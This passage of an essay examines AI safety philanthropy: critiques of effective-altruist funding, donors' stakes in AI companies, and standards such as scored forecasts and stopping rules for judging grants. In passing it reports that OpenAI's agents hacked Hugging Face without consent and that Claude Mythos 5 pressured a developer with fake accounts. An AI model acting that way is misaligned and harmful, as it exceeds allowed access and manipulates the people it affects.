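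The objection isn't a reason for rich people to keep their money, because someone who invests a billion dollars in an AI company has at least as much power over strangers as someone who gives it to AI safety. In *Private virtues, public vices*, a review of the book, Boesch (2024) interprets the book as an account of how to give well, which includes considering how a gift affects democracy.

### Reasons that other people could accept

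*Public justification* is the idea that those who use power over others owe them reasons they could accept despite their different values and beliefs. Philosophers usually apply it to the state, because the state can force people to obey. A law against drunk driving easily meets this standard, since everyone who uses the roads has a reason to want it. A law based only on one church's scripture doesn't meet it, even if the scripture is true, because people outside the church can reasonably reject it. The standard is what reasonable people could accept, so one stubborn person can't veto every law, but philosophers disagree about who counts as reasonable.

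Some arguments for AI safety do better on this test than others. An argument that gives enormous weight to a trillion future people depends on a disputed moral theory. Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today and value their lives as American agencies already do, so a sceptic has to accept much less. A sceptic can still dispute their estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk, but doesn't have to argue about population ethics first.

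Unlike a state, a private donor who pays for experiments on finding hidden objectives in AI systems forces nobody to do anything, and so seems to owe strangers about as much explanation as a donor to an opera house does. Funding research that might speed up AI is different, because it could put people at risk without their consent.

A donor who pays for lobbying wants the state to use its power. Legislators owe the public reasons for the laws they pass, but the donor owes them too, because money affects which arguments legislators hear and most citizens have no lobbyist. The donor should give the public the same argument that legislators get, and disclose having paid for it. Donations to candidates are the hardest to defend on these grounds, because a donor can use them to buy influence without offering any argument.

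Public justification doesn't favour leaving AI unregulated, though. AI companies impose risks on other people too. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face without the consent of anyone there. A donor who pays to prevent regulation also helps decide which risks strangers must bear, and owes them reasons for it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the danger of AI seriously. Some campaigners now address the public directly. The advocacy group ControlAI, for example, pays popular YouTubers. By April 2026, the videos posted on its own channel since the start of 2025 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow had 1.8 million. Persuading voters is more democratic than persuading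 officials in private, provided viewers know who is paying and get reasons they can check.

### Whose money, and whose opinion?

Critics from both left and right attacked the funding of AI safety in 2026. On the left, Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that effective altruism now mostly supports an insular subculture around the tech industry. He contrasts the nearly $490 million that Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risks in 2025 with about $150 million for global health and development. He complains that much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships within the movement.

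The foundation's much larger allocation to GiveWell in 2026 weakens the comparison, but the charge of insularity is harder to dismiss. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. Karnofsky admitted that ideas from friends in the movement mattered a great deal to his foundation.

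Still, funding mostly insiders does not prove favouritism, since malaria research money also goes mostly to malaria researchers. To prove it, a critic would have to know who else could have done the work. Suppose 80% of grantees belong to the movement. If 80% of qualified applicants do too, insiders have no advantage. If only 40% do, insiders are six times as likely as equally qualified outsiders to get a grant. Only the funders have the data to tell these cases apart, and they could publish it without naming anyone.

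On the right, the main complaint is that donors are paying to manufacture public fear of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that public distrust of AI isn't organic. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums. According to Fortune (2025), she traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Her totals have grown quickly, from half a billion dollars in the Techdirt article *2023* to more than $1 billion in Fortune's account and $2.879 billion in a later map of the network.

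The latest total is believable, since Manifund's rough figures for 2025 and 2026 alone add up to $2.42 billion. Fortune describes the earlier $1 billion as money for both studying and reducing the risk, so it could include funding for laboratories that look for hidden objectives as well as for lobbyists. Such totals are good evidence that a few donors built much of the field, but they don't show how much anyone spent on changing public opinion.

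The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, much of it to global health and farm animals, so it is hard to see how all $5.9 billion could have gone to warnings about AI. The group also counted more than $611 million in political donations, and nearly all the candidates who received them were Democrats. That is a lot of political influence, but donors can have many reasons besides AI for supporting Democrats.

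*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a Stanford student newspaper, alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown. It describes a network of political committees, charities and research groups. Planning a campaign is normal politics, but it would be wrong for the groups to pose as unconnected, because their audience would then mistake one opinion for several.

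By September 2026 the Trump administration was regularly attacking effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini sees the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The slogans contain no evidence about whether AI is dangerous and would do poorly under the IRS's methodology test.

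In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This doesn't refute Sacks, because successful propaganda would also produce a worried public. The reach of the campaigns is better evidence against him. The two ControlAI videos had 3.4 million views in total, so even if every view came from a different American adult, they reached little more than 1% of American adults. Other campaigns may have reached more people, but warnings from AI companies' own chief executives presumably did too.

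Opponents of regulation also have rich donors. Nathan Leamer, who accuses "doomers" of having "zero regard for the consequences", runs Build American AI. It is part of Leading the Future, a political network that began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Since both sides have wealthy backers, neither can discredit the other just by pointing to its funders.

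### When donors own shares in AI companies

Some critics think the fear of AI comes from the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco companies that responded to bad news about smoking in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead distract people with possible future risks. Sacks blames the industry's critics for much the same fear. Both could be partly right, but each can explain only the part of the fear that the other does not.

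The two groups also overlap. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too closely tied to the industry, and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, to lead the resistance to it. Tallinn, who has warned that the race to build powerful AI could kill everyone, put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first big funding round, of $124 million, according to Salon (2024). Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leading the foundation's research into the beliefs behind its AI work, then leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

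Tuna and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026.

Promising to give the money away removes much of the personal motive, but another conflict of interest remains. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, the founders' planned giving would shrink by $11.2 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. A foundation that held those shares and funded a campaign to pause AI would be putting its own budget at risk, even if nobody there would profit personally from the shares. The nonprofit that holds Tuna and Moskovitz's stake may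 face the same conflict, but outsiders can't check what it funds without knowing which nonprofit it is.

Stan makes a similar point about outside investigators such as Redwood Research. If AI fortunes pay for the people who check on AI companies, the amount of scrutiny will depend on the companies' share prices. One advantage is that rapid progress in AI would probably increase both the danger and the money for reducing it. But if AI shares crashed, the companies would still have their models, and they might cut their own safety teams just as the outside money ran out.

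A funder's financial conflict of interest can help critics decide which grants to look at closely, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a model behaves the same way whoever owns the shares. A funder with AI shares has a reason to prefer research that makes the products more reliable and to avoid funding campaigns for a pause in AI development. Critics should therefore look for worthwhile projects that such a funder has turned down. If the funder does pay for a campaign that would hurt its own shares, its concern is easier to believe.

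The conflict of interest should make these donors spend too little on restricting AI, except on rules that would protect the leading companies from competitors, though Sacks complains that they spend too much.

### Applicants who are hard to assess

New donors could make the field less dependent on one foundation. Pollard reports that Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". But many of the new donors will be Anthropic employees, who often share an outlook, so they may add less variety than the same number of unconnected donors would. Some people who work with tech donors expect them to give quickly.

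Justin Steele, who directed grants at Google.org for ten years, thinks speed creates a bias. A funder in a hurry picks applicants it can assess quickly, such as those with familiar credentials, a plan full of numbers and an introduction from someone the funder knows. The people with the most direct experience of a problem often have none of these, even when their work is just as good. Steele recalls having to ask a senior vice-president to approve a $2 million grant to a Black-led organisation that worked against gun violence, although Google.org's own rules did not require an executive's approval for a grant that small.

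Steele's most rigorous evidence concerns cash transfers. In a Rwandan trial, young people who received cash did better on several economic measures than those who received job training that cost the same, although the trainees learned more about business. Poor people may therefore know better than a distant expert how to spend money on themselves. Steele admits that sharing out money for a whole community is a different task.

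He also says he would be proved wrong if funders who decide quickly showed no bias against people close to the problem, once researchers account for cost-effectiveness, or if groups led by such people consistently did worse than easily assessed groups with the same funding. He hasn't found evidence of either. He has a stake in the argument, since he now runs organisations that he thinks funders find hard to assess, but few critics of philanthropy are this clear about what would change their minds.

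This evidence is hard to get in AI safety, because both tests require measuring how much good each group does with its money. A funder could still test part of the claim by sending the same applications to two randomly chosen panels, one of people from the field and one that includes outsiders. If the first panel picked many more insiders, the funder would know that its usual reviewers favoured people like themselves, but not which panel had chosen better.

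It is also unclear who is closest to the problem. An organisation that works against gun violence can hire people who have survived shootings, but no AI takeover has happened, so no one has experienced one. The people who know most about the technical risks may be engineers at AI companies. They are easy to assess, but they belong to the industry that Williams wants to keep at a distance. People whom AI has already harmed may also be close to the problem, such as the software developer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured with fake accounts. A funder who wanted to learn from them would probably have to seek them out, because they have no particular reason to apply for an AI safety grant.

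## What should a funder without efficacy metrics have to show?

A funder of AI safety can't report a cost per life saved, but it can publish why it made a grant, what it expected to happen and whether that happened. Funders, their advisers and their critics have proposed several standards of this kind. People can game all of them, though some are much harder to game.

### Reasoning transparency

*Reasoning transparency* means writing so that readers can see what supports each claim and how confident the author is. Muehlhauser (2017) wrote a guide to it for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He wanted readers to be able to judge how much a document should change their minds.

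Muehlhauser recommends opening with the main claims, each linked to the part of the document that argues for it. The author should then show which considerations matter most, how confident they are in each major claim, and what supports it. Readers also want to know what could change the author's mind. He criticises one of his own reports, on carbohydrates and obesity, because readers couldn't tell that randomised trials had influenced his conclusions most.

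Weak support for a claim is acceptable if the author admits that it is weak. In one report, Muehlhauser guessed that a large trial of a sleep treatment might cost $20 million to $50 million, then explained that his figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. Few scientific papers include such an admission, but it helps readers see how little to rely on the number.

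An invented account of an AI safety grant might read like this:

> We think there is a 30% chance that an AI company will adopt this team's test within two years. We base this mainly on the team's last project, which we examined closely, and on conversations with two company researchers, who may have overstated their interest to be polite. We haven't checked whether anyone else is building a similar test. If someone is, we probably won't renew the grant.

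A reader who knows of a rival test can now tell the funder something that would change its decision. This is a higher standard than the IRS's methodology test, which doesn't require a group to say how sure it is.

It is also easy to fake, since anyone can type "30%" and add footnotes. In the comments under Muehlhauser's guide, one reader complains that authors use citations to look rigorous, expecting nobody to follow them up. Spot checks make faking riskier. If a tenth of the claims in a long report lack support, someone who checks ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim, and someone who checks twenty has an 88% chance. But spot checks can't reveal evidence that the author left out.

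### Why Open Philanthropy stopped explaining most grants

By the time the guide appeared, Open Philanthropy no longer wrote detailed explanations of its grants by default. It had generally published one for each grant until September 2016. Karnofsky (2016) announced the change in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*.

One reason was the time it took. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about the risks of advanced AI, and other people had also spent time on them. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because the full case rested on many conversations with experts. Since the public couldn't see the full case, it sent few useful criticisms, and the foundation relied on specialists instead. In policy work, publishing a grantee's plans could also help the grantee's opponents. Karnofsky also worried about harassment and misinterpretation.

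The foundation kept its public database of grants, its annual reviews and detailed accounts of selected grants. Karnofsky thought these would explain the "big picture" and still tell the public more than other funders did.

They can leave an individual grant almost unexplained. In 2022 the foundation gave Redwood Research $10.7 million over 18 months. Its public account was two sentences long. One gave the amount, the period and the purpose ("general support"), and the other described what Redwood does. Readers could not learn from it why the foundation had chosen Redwood or what it hoped the grant would achieve.

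Explaining such a grant costs little money, but it can delay other grants. At $200 an hour, 70 hours of work would cost $14,000, or 0.13% of the grant. But skilled grantmakers are scarce. One who moves $30 million in a year of 2,000 working hours moves $15,000 an hour, so 70 hours of writing could delay about $1 million in grants. This is a good reason not to write a long report on every grant, but it doesn't justify writing only two sentences, because another member of staff could turn the internal case into a page in much less time.

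The shortage of useful criticism is a weaker reason, because outsiders can correct only what they can see. Artūrs Kaņepājs could correct Michael Dickens's estimate because it was published. In an earlier post on openness, Open Philanthropy wrote that preparing public accounts had improved its thinking, partly because grantees corrected it on key points. Internal documents can't fully replace public accounts if grantees never see them.

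A reasonable minimum for any grant above, say, $1 million would be one page stating the main reason for the grant, the main doubt about it, the expected result and what would count as failure.

### Forecasts that someone can score

A funder can also set up a way to check a grantee's promises. Before the funder pays, the two agree in writing on a few outcomes, and the grantee gives each a probability. Once a year they record which outcomes happened, and they keep the ones that didn't on the list.

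Even political work can have such a list. In 2025 a climate advocacy group agreed on one with a donor's advisers, and gave one trade bill only a 20% chance of passing the US House of Representatives. Without a list, a grantee can choose what to report. One grantee told its donor that it had made 20 policy recommendations, and admitted only when pressed that just four had fully or partly taken effect.

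Suppose an invented AI policy group agrees on three targets for the year, and only the second comes true.

| Target | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress requires independent tests of new AI models | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| A federal agency adopts the group's definition of an AI incident | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| A Senate committee approves a bill protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | 65% | No | 0.4225 |

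The squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average of the squared errors is the *Brier score*, here 0.645 ÷ 3 = 0.215. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The group did slightly better than that, but three forecasts prove little. If the committee had approved the whistleblower bill, that one result would have nearly halved the score, to 0.115. The three results had about a 16% chance (0.75 × 0.6 × 0.35) if the group's forecasts were exactly right and a 12.5% chance if each target was really a coin toss, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

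A funder with 15 such grantees would have 45 forecasts a year. If all were as good as these are supposed to be, the results would on average favour the forecasts over coin tosses by nearly 20 to 1. That assumes the targets are independent, but one election could cause grantees to miss half of them.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes that something has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and 0.33 by claiming 90%. But a grantee can get a nearly perfect score by promising to hold 50 meetings and giving that a 99% chance. Worse, a grantee that gives a new law a 25% chance of passing gets a better score if the law fails. A funder should therefore never pay for good scores. It can use them to decide how far to trust the grantee's next forecasts, and judge separately whether the targets are worth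 meeting. If a grantee gives every target a 95% chance, the funder should ask whether the targets are too easy.

Meeting a target also doesn't show that the grant helped, because the agency might have adopted the same definition anyway. Luke Jordan, who has studied the results of aid projects, thinks proposals should state publicly what would happen without the project, according to MIT GOV/LAB, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The policy group might say that the agency had a 60% chance of adopting the definition with the grant and 45% without it. Nobody can check the 45% against an outcome, because the agency decides only once. But critics can dispute it, and the funder can see that it is paying to raise the chance of adoption by 15 percentage points.

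### Deciding in advance what would be too bad

None of these targets would reveal a grant that did harm, and even a small chance of a large enough harm can cancel a grant's expected benefit.

A *worst-case review* therefore has to estimate the size of the harm as well as its probability. In AI policy both estimates will be guesses, but the reviewer can still name a specific way for the grant to go wrong, such as a law that moves AI development to a less careful country, and staff can then watch for it. Someone who wants the grant approved has a reason to list only harmless failures, like a report that nobody reads, so the reviewer should be a person who thinks the grant is a mistake.

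A *stopping rule* is a commitment, made before the money goes out, to end or cut funding if a specific event does or doesn't happen by a set date. It protects a funder from continuing out of habit or loyalty. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security shows that a deadline can suit a particular goal without suiting the danger that goal was meant to reduce.

A badly chosen rule can end good work. Suppose a competent group has a 25% chance each year of getting its bill passed, and a 90% chance of finding a sponsor (a member of Congress who will introduce the bill) within a year. For a hopeless group, the chances are 5% and 30%. The table compares three rules under these assumptions.

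| Stop funding if | Competent groups stopped | Hopeless groups stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The bill fails in the first year | 75% | 95% |
| The bill fails four years in a row | 32% | 81% |
| No sponsor comes forward in the first year | 10% | 70% |

The third rule loses far fewer good groups than the others and produces a result after one year. But it relies on a proxy, which can mislead. A grantee could find a friendly politician who introduces the bill and then forgets about it. Funders can also cheat by writing vague rules or quietly changing them. Publishing the rule, or leaving a copy with an outsider, would make this harder.

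### Who marks the work?

Aid agencies have long rated their own finished projects. Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon compared ratings from eight donors in 183 countries since the 1990s with data on health, education, water, energy and fiscal management. The projects had a small positive effect on outcomes such as school enrolment and infant mortality, but the ratings were related to outcomes only in fiscal management.

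Project designers can raise a rating by setting easy goals or evaluating the project over a short period. Jordan told MIT GOV/LAB that everyone he had met who used the ratings in practice thought people gamed them. An AI safety funder that rated its own work would have even more freedom to game its ratings, because nobody could check them against anything like enrolment figures.

Outsiders should therefore do the retrospective evaluation, and the funder shouldn't choose which grants they look at. A random sample is fairer, though it may miss the rare successes that hits-based giving depends on. If a tenth of grants are hits, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none. The evaluators could also examine the grants the funder claims as hits, as long as they report those separately.

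By contrast, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few big successes can prove the value of its programme, because giving depends on them. In *regranting*, a funder gives individuals a budget to award as they see fit. Manifund's first example is $143,000 that helped start the organisation Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

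A few successes can justify a whole portfolio if someone has measured them, as happened with USAID's innovation fund. But Manifund's evidence of success is that a larger funder, Coefficient Giving, later paid for the work. This suggests Manifund's regrantors are good at finding people Coefficient Giving will want to support, but it doesn't show that anyone is safer.

Publishing failures would correct some of this bias, but a funder's failure is usually also a grantee's. Open Philanthropy worried that good organisations would avoid it if working with it might embarrass them, and it sometimes spent months negotiating over what to publish. A funder could instead publish totals, for example that 22 of 60 grants had met their main target, and name grantees only with their consent. It could still disclose small failures and hide large ones, so an outside evaluator should see the full list.

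Criticism is more useful before the money goes out. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, pays outside evaluators 2% of the money donors allocate to them. An evaluator trusted with $10 million earns $200,000, which should attract able people, and donors can see records of the evaluators' debates. But an evaluator who persuades donors to keep their money earns nothing for it.

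A critic whose job is to find faults needs different terms, perhaps a fixed fee plus a bonus only for faults that change the funder's decision. The critic might still go easy on the funder to get more work, so the contract should let the critic publish the findings without the funder's approval.

### Judging the design

Governments face a similar problem when they compare aid agencies, because no single measure covers the impact of schools, clinics and roads. *Bracing for Impact* (Wickstead and Ritchie, 2026) describes a method, still in development for the Center for Global Development, that compares how well agencies set their projects up to succeed. It reports that agencies differ substantially in how far they require staff to follow good design principles.

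*A Puzzle with Missing Pieces*, a study of World Bank projects, gives some evidence that better-designed projects are more likely to succeed. Its signs of good design include analysis done before the project began and the contribution of the design staff, who were more valuable if they had worked on earlier Bank projects. This evidence is only as reliable as its measure of success, and donors' ratings are a poor measure. 3ie, an organisation that promotes evidence in development, argues that many of the most serious failures come from misunderstanding the problem before choosing a solution.

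Goldemberg and colleagues found that the best predictor of a project's results was how well it suited the country. They used a machine-learning model to map project documents by similarity, and treated documents far from their sector's average as better adapted to local conditions. This is a clever way to study past projects, but a funder couldn't use it openly to choose new ones, because applicants would write unusual proposals to score well.

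The Center for Global Development's *Can We Benchmark Development Agencies on Impact?* proposes comparing agencies' largest programmes with lists of methods backed by strong evidence. In primary schools, for example, $100 spent on lesson guides, materials and teacher training can produce as much learning as three or four years of good schooling, while computers without training or software achieve almost nothing.

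AI safety has no such list. A reviewer can still ask who would use a project's results, whether the applicants have spoken to those people, which step is most likely to fail and whether the work would also make AI more capable. The invented policy group would do better on these questions if it had asked the federal agency what kind of definition it needed. AI has made polished proposals easy to produce, so reviewers should ask these questions in an interview. Even an excellent design can depend on a false theory, as the use of heart drugs in the CAST trial did.

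### Reasons to ask for less

All this takes time that grantees could spend on their work. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes AI safety groups that apply to five funders and answer the same questions on slightly different forms. Shared forms and targets would remove much of this burden. Recording whether three targets were met takes minutes, but agreeing on good ones takes longer, and a group with several funders may have to negotiate with each.

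Measurement can also damage the work. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* argues that aid agencies under political pressure to show quick, measurable results control their field staff tightly to produce the numbers. This can ruin projects that depend on staff using their own judgement, as researchers and lobbyists do. Eldridge (2026), in *The Devil Is in the DLIs*, gives a similar warning about American plans to pay for health results under agreements with more than 30 countries. Good indicators are slow and difficult to design, and bad ones could disrupt patients' care. Both are good arguments against making payment depend on a target, but they have less force against a forecast that the funder uses only to learn.

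Grantees may also set easy targets. Hughes (2026), in *Before funding the next aid project, ask what became of the last*, describes how conscientious people come to do this. If attendance at a business class wins a renewal, the director has a reason to schedule another class before finding out whether the first one helped anyone earn a steadier living. Stated probabilities make safe targets easier to spot, but grantees will still choose them if the funder praises ambition while renewing only the groups that met their targets.

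The need for secrecy is a stronger objection in policy work. A group can't announce in January which senators it hopes to persuade in March, but it can tell the funder then and publish the names after the vote. Karnofsky already planned to delay publishing sensitive grants, which he expected to be rare. Manifund makes everything on its platform public and can still complete grants within days, which shows that openness needn't be slow, but not that it would work in a fight over a bill. Where publication could lead to harassment, an outside auditor could read the files and publish only a verdict.

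Supporters of *trust-based philanthropy* go further and argue that funders should generally ask for less, because the people doing the work know it best. They favour flexible, long-term grants with little paperwork. They have a good case against long reports that nobody reads, and the aid research on tight control supports them. Much AI safety funding already comes on such terms, including the general support for Redwood.

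Trust is harder to justify when a grant could harm people who never agreed to it. It is also a weak safeguard in a small field, where a funder may trust grantees mainly because they are friends or share its outlook. A funder can still give flexible money for five years and ask for only three forecasts and a stopping rule. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from development aid, so nobody knows whether monitoring would improve AI safety work. A funder could at least measure the burden by requiring forecasts from a random half of its grantees and comparing how much time each half spends on reporting.

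| Standard | What it guards against | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning transparency | Claims that sound more certain than they are | That the reasoning is correct |
| Scored forecasts | Inflated promises and forgotten failures | That the grant caused the result |
| Worst-case review | Harms that nobody considered | How likely those harms really are |
| Stopping rule | Funding a failure out of habit | That the projects that continue are working |
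| Outside retrospective evaluation | Generous marks for the funder's own work | Whether a catastrophe became less likely |
| Published failures | A record made up only of successes | How many failures remain hidden |
| Paid critics | Approval from friendly reviewers | That no serious fault remains |
| Design-based assessment | Careless plans and misdiagnosed problems | That a good plan will succeed |
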